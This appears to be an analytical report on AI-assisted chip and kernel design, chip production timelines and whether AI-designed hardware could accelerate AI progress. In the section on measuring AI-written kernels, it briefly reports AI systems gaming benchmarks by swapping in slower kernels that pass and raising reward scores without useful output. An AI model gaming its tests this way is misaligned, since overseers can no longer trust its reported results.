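| TPU arithmetic circuit | Fewer bits | No figure |

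The scheduling result concerns Borg, the program that assigns jobs to Google's machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if half its processor cores are idle. AlphaEvolve looked for a better way to rank the machines that have room for a job, and found this formula:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. Borg would choose the first machine. The job would have left the second with 48 gigabytes of free memory but only one free core to use it.

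AlphaEvolve developed the formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then installed it across its fleet, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources. This is not a 0.7% gain in AI training, because the formula deals with ordinary processor cores and memory, and Google's fleet does much more than train AI. Google preferred the formula to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

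The kernel result is more directly about training. A large matrix multiplication doesn't fit in a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides it into tiles. If the tiles are too big, they don't fit either, and if they are too small, the chip spends too much time moving data. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tile size in a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It tuned the rule on half of a set of real input sizes, and engineers checked it on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

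The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up only a small part of the training time. When a kernel accounts for a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is:

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the part in brackets is about 0.19. A saving of 0.01 therefore means f was about 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time before the change. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, the 2026 survey, reaches the same figure. In a 100-day training run, the kernel would have taken 5.3 days before the change and 4.3 days after it. Cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only 5.3 days.

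A 1% gain is worth having on a training run that costs many millions of dollars, but it would take about 70 successive 1% gains to match a chip that is twice as fast.

AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel that Google uses to run a language model on GPUs, not to train one. Attention is the step in which the model relates each word to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. If the kernel took a fifth of the running time, for example, making it 32% faster would save about 5% of the total.

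Google also used AlphaEvolve on the TPU itself, to reduce the size and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the part of the chip that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the circuit's RTL to remove some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, the EDA tools that process the RTL independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

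Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026) suggests that this work has gone further. In it, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPU. The update does not identify the circuit or give its savings in power or area. But it reports that Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, which is better evidence of the tool's usefulness than one circuit that other tools could also have improved.

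According to the same update, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better cache replacement policies, a task that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory for data that a computer is likely to need again, and the policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. The comparison covers only research time, and the machines themselves may have sped up by much less.

Other companies have reported larger gains. Google DeepMind writes that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with AlphaEvolve. Substrate, which is developing chip-manufacturing technology, made its circuit-printing simulations run several times as fast. Google's own kernels probably had less room for improvement because specialists had already spent years on them. More companies can now look for such gains because Google has made AlphaEvolve generally available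 to its cloud customers, according to Google engineer Tamulevičius.

### How researchers measure AI-written kernels

The best-known test of AI-written kernels is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford. They range from single operations to whole sections of a model. For each task, a program runs the new kernel and a reference version on the same inputs, checks that the outputs agree to within a small tolerance, and times both. The main score is called fast_p:

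fast_p = tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the reference ÷ all tasks

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 tasks and writes 80 correct kernels. If 30 of them are faster than the reference and 10 are more than twice as fast, then fast_1 is 30% and fast_2 is 10%. Both scores leave out the other 50 correct kernels because using them would bring no speedup.

The difference between correct and fast can be large. The survey includes results from one study that used an expanded set of 264 tasks and compared each kernel with the output of TorchInductor, an optimising compiler:

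| System | Correct | Correct and faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 43.7% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | 59.8% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 with extra training on kernels, one attempt | 77.0% | 21.8% |
| MakoraGenerate, an agent built on the specially trained GPT-5 | 97.4% | 72.9% |

These models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The agent's advantage is likely to last longer, because it can test a kernel and revise it. But more feedback doesn't always help. In KernelBench's experiments, giving models a detailed breakdown of where a kernel spent its time improved most results but made two of the three models worse at the hardest tasks.

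A kernel's reported speedup also depends on what it is compared with. PyTorch, the software in which many researchers write AI models, normally runs operations one after another, which wastes time moving data between them. An AI-written kernel can easily run faster than this. One system in the survey, PEAK, made kernels 19.5 times as fast on average, but it started from unoptimised ones. A company deciding whether to use a new kernel needs to compare it with the one it would otherwise run.

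AI systems can also exploit the test. Some replace a faulty kernel with a simpler, slower one that passes, instead of fixing it. Others, trained with rewards for speed, learn to raise their scores without producing useful kernels. Even a kernel written without these tricks may have been tested on only a few input sizes and could be slow or wrong on others. Some newer benchmarks therefore use inputs the agent has not seen, and one puts the kernels into the programs companies use to serve models.

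### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta has one of the largest reported deployments of AI-written kernels. It runs more than 1,500 models to choose and rank advertisements, on Nvidia and AMD chips and its own MTIA accelerators. An engineer tells Meta's KernelEvolve system which operation to speed up, on which chip and by how much. A language model then writes candidate kernels, which the system tests and stores in a tree. Each kernel's score is the reference implementation's running time divided by its own, or zero if it gives wrong answers. The search often covers hundreds of versions, and it can abandon one branch and return to another.

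Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, reports gains for whole models. On MTIA chips, KernelEvolve increased one advertising model's training throughput by more than 25%, so the same training takes at least 20% less time. On Nvidia chips, it increased another model's inference throughput by more than 60%, so Meta could serve the same requests with roughly 38% fewer chips. The second comparison is demanding because the original model already used an optimising compiler and Nvidia's own kernels.

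These gains are much larger than Google's 1%, but each applies to a single model rather than to all of Meta's computing. Meta's models also use many unusual operations that the chipmakers' libraries don't cover, so there was more room for improvement. On individual operations, *KernelEvolve* reports speeds 1.25 to 17 times those of the PyTorch versions.

Meta's benchmark results are less clear. The blog post states that KernelEvolve's kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks were correct and faster than the reference. The technical paper reports only that they were correct, so the survey lists no speed result. In the paper's separate test of basic operations, KernelEvolve's kernel for addition was correct but no use, because after 50 rounds of search it ran at 0.70 times the speed of the reference.

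KernelEvolve may matter most for new chips. No public language model has learned to program MTIA, because its manuals are confidential, so Meta gives the system the relevant pages as it works. Meta expects to prepare for future chips by also supplying documents, instead of writing thousands of kernels by hand. *AccelOpt*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, describes agents that optimise kernels for Amazon's Trainium accelerators without optimisation advice from experts. The agents learn from earlier pairs of slow and fast kernels.

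A chip without the right kernels may be impossible to use. If even one operation has no kernel for MTIA, Meta may have to run part of the model on separate servers. In one case, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. AI that can write the missing kernels quickly therefore makes a new chip useful sooner. OpenAI has used its coding agent, Codex, to write kernels for Jalapeño.

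KernelEvolve also contains a small feedback loop. It saves successful techniques for later searches, and Meta uses records of its work to train smaller models that write better kernels with less computation. These models specialise in kernels, so the loop makes them better at only one part of AI development.

### Which parts of the process fit together

A full hardware loop would need AI to connect all of these kinds of work. The survey divides the infrastructure into seven stages and lists what researchers have tried with language models in each:

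| Stage | What language models have worked on | Gaps in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Inference circuits, a TPU arithmetic circuit | Large training chips |
| Kernel development | Kernels for many types of chip | Few tests inside complete systems |
| Compilation | Rules for optimising programs | Few tests of total training time |
| Deployment and serving | Dividing models among chips, directing users' requests | Choosing number precision together with that division |
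| Operation | Scheduling jobs, diagnosing failures | Saving progress for recovery, working around slow machines |
| Data supply | Preparing training data | Loading data fast enough to keep chips busy |
| Power management | Lower-power circuits, cooling forecasts | Limiting the power of AI jobs |

A large training run uses thousands of chips that must stay in sync, so one slow machine can delay the rest, and a failure can destroy all the work since the last saved copy. The survey found no language-model system that addresses either problem, although ordinary software does.

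Deployment decisions can be valuable because they affect the whole training run. An agent called OptiCo found a way to divide a model among 16 GPUs that was 2% faster than the best expert setting. The survey puts the saving at about 1,280 GPU-hours over a long run, for a search that cost 26 cents in language-model fees. But agents like this need accurate measurements. When another agent, Primus, had to rely on rough estimates of speed, a simple search through 530 settings found a better setting than Primus did. Replacing the estimates with figures based on real measurements raised the agent's projected throughput by 36%.

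Researchers have connected a few of the stages. They have tested AI-written kernels in the programs that serve language models, and they have used power measurements to guide changes to circuits. But *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* finds no study that tests AI-written kernels on an AI-designed accelerator. The link from data supply to power management is also untested.

The missing link between chips and kernels matters because a chip's real speed depends on both its circuit and the kernels it runs. An AI system that is given only a circuit's size, power use and clock rate might add arithmetic units that sit idle waiting for data. If it could also write kernels for each candidate design and time them in simulation, it could find the problem and change the circuit before tape-out.

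Companies may be ahead of the published research here. Architect Labs reports that its AI system produced both Redwood's circuits and its software, but outside researchers have not measured how much the combined approach helped. Meta's experience with MTIA suggests that writing kernels for an unfamiliar chip is no longer a major obstacle if the AI has an accurate description of the chip and a way to run the code.

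## How long does one turn of the hardware loop take?

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, should take about three and a half years to go from the start of design to large-scale production, and design takes less than half of that time. If AI made design ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the whole process would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the time is spent manufacturing and testing the chip, producing it in quantity, and installing it in data centres with enough electricity to run it.

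### Typical times for each stage

A company that designs a specialised chip from scratch typically needs 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. The first finished chips usually arrive about six months after tape-out, according to a Reuters figure repeated in OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*. During those six months, suppliers make the masks, and the foundry builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Each chip then goes into a package that connects it to a circuit board.

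Most of the six months goes on processing the wafers. This takes an industry average of 11 to 13 weeks, and up to 15 for chips as advanced as 7 nanometres, according to museum-digital, an online reference site. ECIA, an electronics trade association, says final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. That leaves roughly three to eleven weeks for making the masks and moving the chips between factories.

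Some chips take longer. Silicon Forward's *The Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing Process* cites figures from the chipmaker Renesas of 16 to 18 weeks to make the wafers and another 8 to 10 weeks for packaging and testing. Processing time rises with a chip's complexity, so a 3-nanometre accelerator like Jalapeño probably takes longer than average.

When the first chips come back, engineers run software on them and look for faults, a stage they call bring-up. If a fault requires a second tape-out, that adds months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. If the chips work, the company checks that they are reliable enough for production and the foundry starts to make more of them. How long this takes depends on how many chips the customer wants and whether it has somewhere to put them.

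| Stage | Typical time | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18 to 24 months | 9 or 16 months, depending on the starting point |
| Tape-out to first chips | About 6 months | About 6 months |
| First chips to first deployment | Varies | About 7 months (planned) |
| First deployment to high volume | Varies | About 12 months (planned) |

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI (2026) said when it announced Jalapeño in June 2026 that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the time at about 16 months, with design starting in the middle of 2024 and tape-out in November 2025.

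The nine-month and 16-month counts start at different points. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI's engineers, measures the nine months from the first RTL, so the engineers must have started writing RTL in about February 2025. OpenAI's timeline shows that they settled on a concept for the architecture earlier, in late 2024. The 16 months include that earlier work and the hiring of the first team members.

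Other statements about the schedule are harder to reconcile. According to Capital Brief, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had been working with Broadcom for 18 months. That would put tape-out about 19 months after the work began. Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI would finalise its design within a few months, but by OpenAI's later count its engineers were only starting on the RTL then. Either the report was too optimistic or OpenAI changed its plans. A summary line in the June announcement also describes the chip as "developed from design to production in nine months", which is wrong because production comes long after tape-out.

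The 16-month figure is the better estimate of one turn of the hardware loop, because designers have to decide what to build before they can write RTL. It may be a little too high for later chips, because OpenAI will already have hired its first chip designers.

It also makes the project look less exceptional. A new design typically takes at least 18 months, which is twice as long as nine months but only two months longer than 16. AI is not the only explanation for the difference. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses a lot of its own circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues accept that AI accelerated the work, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very good team.

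### What AI contributed

In August 2026, Shan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's models had cut the area of Jalapeño's SIMD units by 8% and of its matrix units by 10%. SIMD units, also called vector units, apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and matrix units multiply matrices.

OpenAI gave a higher figure for the vector units in November. According to 凤凰网, the company now estimates savings of about 13% there and 10% in the matrix units, and says tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. The November figures count only the area of the circuits' basic cells, which may explain why the two estimates differ.

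One of the redesigned multipliers was about 15% smaller and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI began this work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model far weaker than its current ones. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the models had found "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised.

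Smaller circuits make a chip better, but they don't necessarily mean it is finished sooner. If a unit shrinks by 13%, about 15% more of them fit in the same space. The chip as a whole gains less because it also needs room for memory and connections.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how engineers used AI models to explore possible circuits and shorten each round of design, measurement and verification. According to ServeTheHome, the engineers could still make major changes on the day they froze the RTL.

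OpenAI's work with AMD gives a rough idea of how much AI can speed up one part of chip design. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in measures of power, performance and area, and equates them to about a year of normal progress in less than five months. That is about 2.4 times the usual pace, but for improving existing blocks, not for designing a whole GPU. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture.

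AI also helped after tape-out. Once OpenAI had working chips, its engineers used Codex to write kernels for three openly available models that were not in the original plan. All three were running at high performance within two months. OpenAI found that the AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those its experts wrote.

Shan and colleagues add that engineers closely guided the early kernel work, then left much more of it to an internal version of Codex. In less than two weeks, the chip's throughput more than doubled at some settings. Bring-up would probably have taken longer if people had written every kernel.

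### From tape-out to high volume

By late August 2026, OpenAI had been testing the physical chips for about three months, according to Shan and colleagues. This suggests the chips arrived in May, six months after tape-out. They may have arrived sooner, because a timeline in OpenAI's talk shows Codex running in early 2026.

OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Axios reports that only a limited number of systems will be in place by then. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output near the end. High-volume production would therefore come about 25 months after tape-out.

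These dates could slip, as earlier ones did. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* relayed a report that OpenAI had already postponed the chip's planned rollout from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest.

An experienced chipmaker can move faster than the 13 months planned for Jalapeño. Nvidia took about ten months with its Rubin accelerator. It reached the same kind of tape-out in October 2025, and Shan and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers.

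### How much faster design would help

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the speedup of a whole process when only one part of it gets faster. Suppose design takes D months, everything after tape-out takes P months, and AI makes design k times as fast. Then:

overall speedup = (D + P) ÷ (D/k + P)

For Jalapeño, D is 16 months and P is 25 months, so the whole process takes 41 months. If design were ten times as fast, it would take 1.6 months and the total would fall to 26.6 months, making the whole process about 1.5 times as fast. Even if design took no time, the process would take 25 months.

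The answer depends on where the count begins and ends:

| Design time | End point | Total now | Total with design ten times as fast | Overall speedup | Speedup if design were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | High volume | 41 months | 27 months | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 16 months | First deployment | 29 months | 15 months | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 months | High volume | 34 months | 26 months | 1.3 | 1.4 |
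| 9 months | First deployment | 22 months | 14 months | 1.6 | 1.7 |

High volume is usually the more relevant end point, because a few racks of chips add little to the computing power of a company as large as OpenAI. But first deployment might matter more if even a small number of new chips could do something the old ones could not.

The table assumes that AI has no effect after tape-out. Jalapeño's kernels show that this is too pessimistic. If design still took 16 months but the later stages took half as long, the total would fall from 41 months to 28.5. That is a speedup of 1.4, nearly as large as the speedup from designing ten times as fast. With both improvements, the total would be about 14 months, a speedup of 2.9.

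Companies also work on several chips at once, so a company can release a new chip every year even if each one takes three years. However, this overlap doesn't make the feedback any faster. OpenAI's second chip is already well into development and its third is taking shape, but the company has yet to deploy its first, Jalapeño. The engineers working on the second chip therefore can't get help from models that Jalapeño runs at scale. If design took two months instead of 16, they could start later, use better models, and know more about what those models need from a chip.

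### What could shorten the physical stages

A company can improve a chip by making a revised version, called a stepping, that keeps most of the original design. OpenAI's first Jalapeño chips were the A0 stepping. A second, B0, was at the foundry by August 2026, and Shan and colleagues report that it delivers about 25% more performance per watt. According to the circuit-board supplier ALLPCB, a small change may affect only a few of the metal layers that wire a chip together, in which case the company can keep many of its masks. AI could make steppings more frequent by finding improvements quickly, but each stepping would still have to go through the foundry.

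Changing the design on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) doesn't require a foundry, which is why Architect Labs can revise Redwood within 48 hours. But companies are unlikely to train large models on them, because FPGAs are slower and less efficient than dedicated chips.

Simulation can move some of the work earlier. OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues. With a simulator this accurate, engineers and AI agents can write and tune much of the software while the foundry is still making the chips.

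Automating the factories further would probably not save much time. museum-digital describes production in advanced factories as already completely automated. Wafers take months mainly because the foundry has to add their layers one after another, and replacing the remaining staff with robots would not change that.

However, some of this time is probably spent waiting. Reuters noted that OpenAI could get its chips in less than six months if it paid substantially more. A foundry can speed up one customer's wafers by moving them to the front of the queue, but this delays other customers' wafers. Factories would need spare capacity or faster machines to deliver every chip sooner.

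### What limits production now

Packaging has been one of the main bottlenecks. An accelerator needs its memory very close to its processing units, and TSMC joins the two with a process called CoWoS. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that CoWoS capacity was short and that Nvidia and AMD had reserved much of the upcoming supply. Broadcom's help with chip design could not get OpenAI a place in TSMC's packaging queue.

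Memory was also scarce. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips, and two of its makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, were giving priority to existing customers. Tom's Hardware counted six HBM modules around each Jalapeño chip in photographs. A faster design process does not increase the supply of these modules, although AI could help indirectly by designing chips that need less memory for the same work.

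Finished chips then need electricity. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI's main constraint is data-centre power, not money or floor space. Getting a new grid connection often takes longer than constructing the building or obtaining the chips. Some companies therefore generate their own power on site, as xAI does with gas turbines at its Colossus 2 data centre.

OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. A rack of 128 chips and the rack of ordinary processors that controls it together draw about 160 kilowatts. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, 100 megawatts would power about 625 of these pairs, or 80,000 chips. Those chips would need nearly half a million HBM modules.

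OpenAI is already looking for more space. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy* reports talks about putting around 300 megawatts of the chips in a single data centre, which would be about 240,000 chips by the same arithmetic. OpenAI and Broadcom's full plan is for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators by the end of 2029, about three years after the first deployment. OpenAI (2025) originally expected the first racks in the second half of 2026, so the start is only just on schedule.

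### Replacing and adding chips

A better chip raises a company's total computing power only gradually, because most of the machines in use at any time contain older chips. If power is the limit, the gain from replacing some of them is:

gain in total computing = share of power moved to the new chip × (g − 1)

Here g is the new chip's work per watt divided by the old chip's. In OpenAI's tests on three models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. Suppose a company runs 3 gigawatts of older accelerators and moves a tenth of that power, 300 megawatts, to chips for which g is 1.5. Its total computing rises by only 5%.

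If the company can find another 300 megawatts, it can add the new chips and keep all the old ones, which raises its total by 15%. Adding more of the old chips instead would have raised it by 10%, so the better design again accounts for only 5 percentage points. When a company is expanding quickly, much of its growth can come from buying more chips and power, which an outsider might mistake for the effect of better design.

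The true value of g may also be lower than these tests suggest. OpenAI supplied the results, although Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in its laboratory. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and reaches customers first. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its published results, but about the same output per dollar.

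Jalapeño will affect training only indirectly at first, because the chip is for inference. It could take over users' requests from Nvidia GPUs, which OpenAI could then use to train new models. OpenAI is also considering using its own chips for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*.

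## Would AI-designed chips make AI progress accelerate?

AI progress would probably accelerate if AI could do all the research behind better chips, although the first rounds of improvement would be slow. Past research has improved chips so quickly that, if AI took over the research, each doubling of performance could take less time than the one before. But new chips take years to reach data centres in large numbers, and the current kind of chip may only be able to become about 200 times more energy efficient.

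### The condition for acceleration

Better chips let AI do more research, but each improvement may need more research than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Progress accelerates only if the amount of research being done grows faster than the amount each new improvement needs.

The returns parameter, r, compares the two. It is the number of times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. Cumulative research means all the work done so far, so a field that has used 1,000 years of researchers' time needs another 1,000 to double it. If H is chip performance and R is cumulative research, then in suitable units:

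H = R^r

When r is 4, doubling R doubles H four times, which makes chips 16 times as good. When r is 0.8, doubling R makes them only 1.74 times as good.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month is proportional to H, because chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers. To double H, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, but AI gets through that research twice as fast. So:

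time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows, even though AI is still improving the chips it runs on.

The table below works this out for a first doubling that takes 24 months. That is close to the recent pace. Rahman estimates that AI chips' speed has grown 36% a year, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The last column adds a delay before each new chip comes into use.

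| Doubling of chip performance | r = 0.8 (months) | r = 4 (months) | r = 4 with a 24-month wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0 | 24.0 | 48.0 |
| Second | 28.5 | 14.3 | 38.3 |
| Third | 33.9 | 8.5 | 32.5 |
| Fourth | 40.4 | 5.0 | 29.0 |
| Fifth | 48.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Total | 174.8 | 54.8 | 174.8 |

Both values of r are realistic for some kinds of research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates an r of 0.83 for Stockfish, a leading chess program, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true value could be above 1. The article also cites an estimate of 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole. The hardware loop would accelerate only if chips had an unusually high r, and the historical record suggests that they do.

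Acceleration of this kind has happened before. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives the example of human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Growth sped up because a larger population could both grow more food and think of better ways to grow it.

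### What a delay does

The 24-month wait in the table is roughly the time OpenAI expects between Jalapeño's tape-out and high-volume production. With that wait, the first five doublings at r = 4 take as long as they would at r = 0.8 without the wait. Later doublings still get a little shorter, but none can take less than 24 months, however high r is.

This calculation assumes that each new chip is only twice as good as the last. In practice, AI would continue its research during the wait, so the next design could be a bigger improvement. Suppose every generation takes four years, AI runs on the same chips throughout each generation, and the first new generation is twice as good as the old one. With r at 4, the second generation would be three times as good as the first, the third nine times as good as the second, and the fourth about 500 times as good as the third.

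A delay therefore limits how often chips improve, but in this simple model it does not limit how much they improve each time. A 500-fold leap is hard to believe, however, because researchers learn how to make smaller transistors largely by making and testing them, and they could not do this for several generations of technology at once.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this problem mathematically. Many models of self-improving AI use equations in which every gain feeds back instantly. When r is above 1, those equations give a singularity, where capability becomes infinite at a definite date. In the third column of the table, that date is about 59 months after the start. Researchers rarely expect this literally, but they often treat it as a sign that growth would become extremely fast.

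Ord shows that a singularity is impossible if each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of trips then fit into any finite period. This holds even if each trip multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If the trips shorten fast enough, however, a small fixed gain on each one is enough to produce a singularity. Ord's result rules out only a singularity, since growth with a fixed delay can still be faster than exponential, as the four-year example shows.

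A 1985 example from the computer scientist Solomonoff, which Ord cites, shows how much depends on the delay. Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work that doubles computing speed every two years. AI running on the faster computers would achieve the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. The example assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, which is like setting r infinitely high, and that new chips come into use as soon as AI has designed them.

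Forethought expects the delays to shrink as AI invents faster ways to build and equip factories. It points out that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brainpower, within days, which suggests that doubling computing power doesn't have to take months or years. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to make a general-purpose processor in a similar way.

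In the fastest of Forethought's three scenarios, AI software improves enormously within months and shortens the delays before the hardware loop takes over. In the slowest, delays initially hold progress to about its 2020–2024 pace before it speeds up. So the speed of the hardware loop may depend heavily on how much software advances have already improved AI.

### Forethought's estimate of r

Davidson and colleagues estimate r for chips in four steps:

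1. Historical data suggest that r is about 5 when all the inputs to hardware research double.
2. AI would at first supply only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of those inputs. This reduces r to about 3.
3. Better chips allow AI to become more capable as well as more numerous. This might double r to about 6.
4. Researchers have already found many of the easier ideas. This lowers r to about 4.

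They then allow for a further reduction, because some experts think the current way of making chips is near its limits, but still expect r to be "comfortably above 1".

The figure of 5 comes from Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson compared how fast two quantities had grown. One was the amount of calculation that a dollar buys, and the other was cumulative spending on semiconductor research, adjusted for inflation. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives r. The detailed *Takeoff speeds report* contains results for several periods:

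| Period | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in calculation per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% a year | 61% a year | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% a year | 23% a year | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% a year | 28% a year | 5.2 |

Even the lowest of these is far above 1. More recent price-performance figures don't point to a collapse either. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces figures from the AI research group Epoch AI that show the amount of computation a dollar buys doubling every 2.1 years. At 28% a year, it would double every two and a half years.

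The result depends on whose research counts. Davidson used spending across the semiconductor industry, roughly $70 billion a year, although GPUs are only one of its products. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that spending on AI chips alone has probably grown faster, which would make r lower. For example, Nvidia's research spending grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. Dividing the 28% growth for GPUs by 14% gives an r of 2, less than half of Davidson's figure. This is probably too low, because Nvidia's chips also benefited from research at TSMC and ASML.

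Calculation per dollar may also overstate how much chips have improved for AI, because memory has not kept up. In the Epoch AI figures, memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory supplies data) doubles only every 4.1 years. If bandwidth were the limit, performance would have grown by about 17% a year, and r would be about 3 instead of 5.

### Testing the adjustments

The reduction from 5 to 3 assumes that thinking and the other inputs, such as laboratories and test wafers, can partly replace each other. Ten times as much thinking with the same equipment would then produce about four times as much research (10^0.6). If researchers could not use their extra ideas without more equipment, the same increase would produce almost no extra research. The 60% share is also assumed, not measured. However, it would have to be as low as 20% to reduce an r of 5 to 1, so a moderate error would not change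 the conclusion.

The figure rises from 3 to 6 because better chips increase research effort in two ways. If chips become twice as good, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. It can also train a larger model on the new chips, which Davidson and colleagues estimate at least doubles what each unit of computing achieves. Research effort then rises fourfold when chip performance doubles, which has the same effect on the condition for acceleration as doubling r.

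This second benefit takes longer to arrive, because the company first needs enough of the new chips for a large training run and then has to carry out the run. A chip built only for inference, such as Jalapeño, provides no direct benefit of this kind. The benefit would also shrink if larger models stopped being much better at research. Without this step, the final estimate would be 2 instead of 4.

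The last adjustment, from 6 to 4, is a judgement about the future, but it is consistent with the fall in r of about 40% between the first two periods in Davidson's data. r would probably not stay at 4. In Davidson's model, it falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits, so the hardware loop would accelerate for a while and then slow down. The later rows of the r = 4 columns in the first table are therefore too optimistic.

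The table below shows how much changing one or two assumptions affects the final estimate. The last factor, two thirds, comes from Forethought's reduction from 6 to 4.

| Assumptions | Calculation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's | 5 × 0.6 × 2 × 2/3 | 4.0 |
| Historical returns as in 2008–2018 | 4.3 × 0.6 × 2 × 2/3 | 3.4 |
| No benefit from more capable AI | 5 × 0.6 × 1 × 2/3 | 2.0 |
| Only Nvidia's research counts | 2 × 0.6 × 2 × 2/3 | 1.6 |
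| Only Nvidia's research counts, and no benefit from more capable AI | 2 × 0.6 × 1 × 2/3 | 0.8 |

The value of r falls below 1 only if two pessimistic assumptions are combined. This supports Forethought's view that acceleration is more likely than not, but the estimate of 4 is much less certain than the claim that r is above 1.

### Moore's law and the number of researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher now contributes much less to the rate of progress, which may seem to contradict the idea that chip research would accelerate.

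The two are compatible. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to an earlier version of the study, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips more than 30 million times as dense. It argues that it would be unsurprising if the next doubling took more effort than the first. An 18-fold increase in researchers over 25 doublings means that each doubling needed only about 12% more researchers than the last, while AI running on chips twice as good could supply 100% more.

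Bloom and colleagues count the researchers at work in a given year, whereas r depends on cumulative research. The two grow at the same rate only if yearly effort has been rising steadily for a long time, which has not happened in chip research. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a year's work used to add about 10% to the cumulative total and now adds about 6%.

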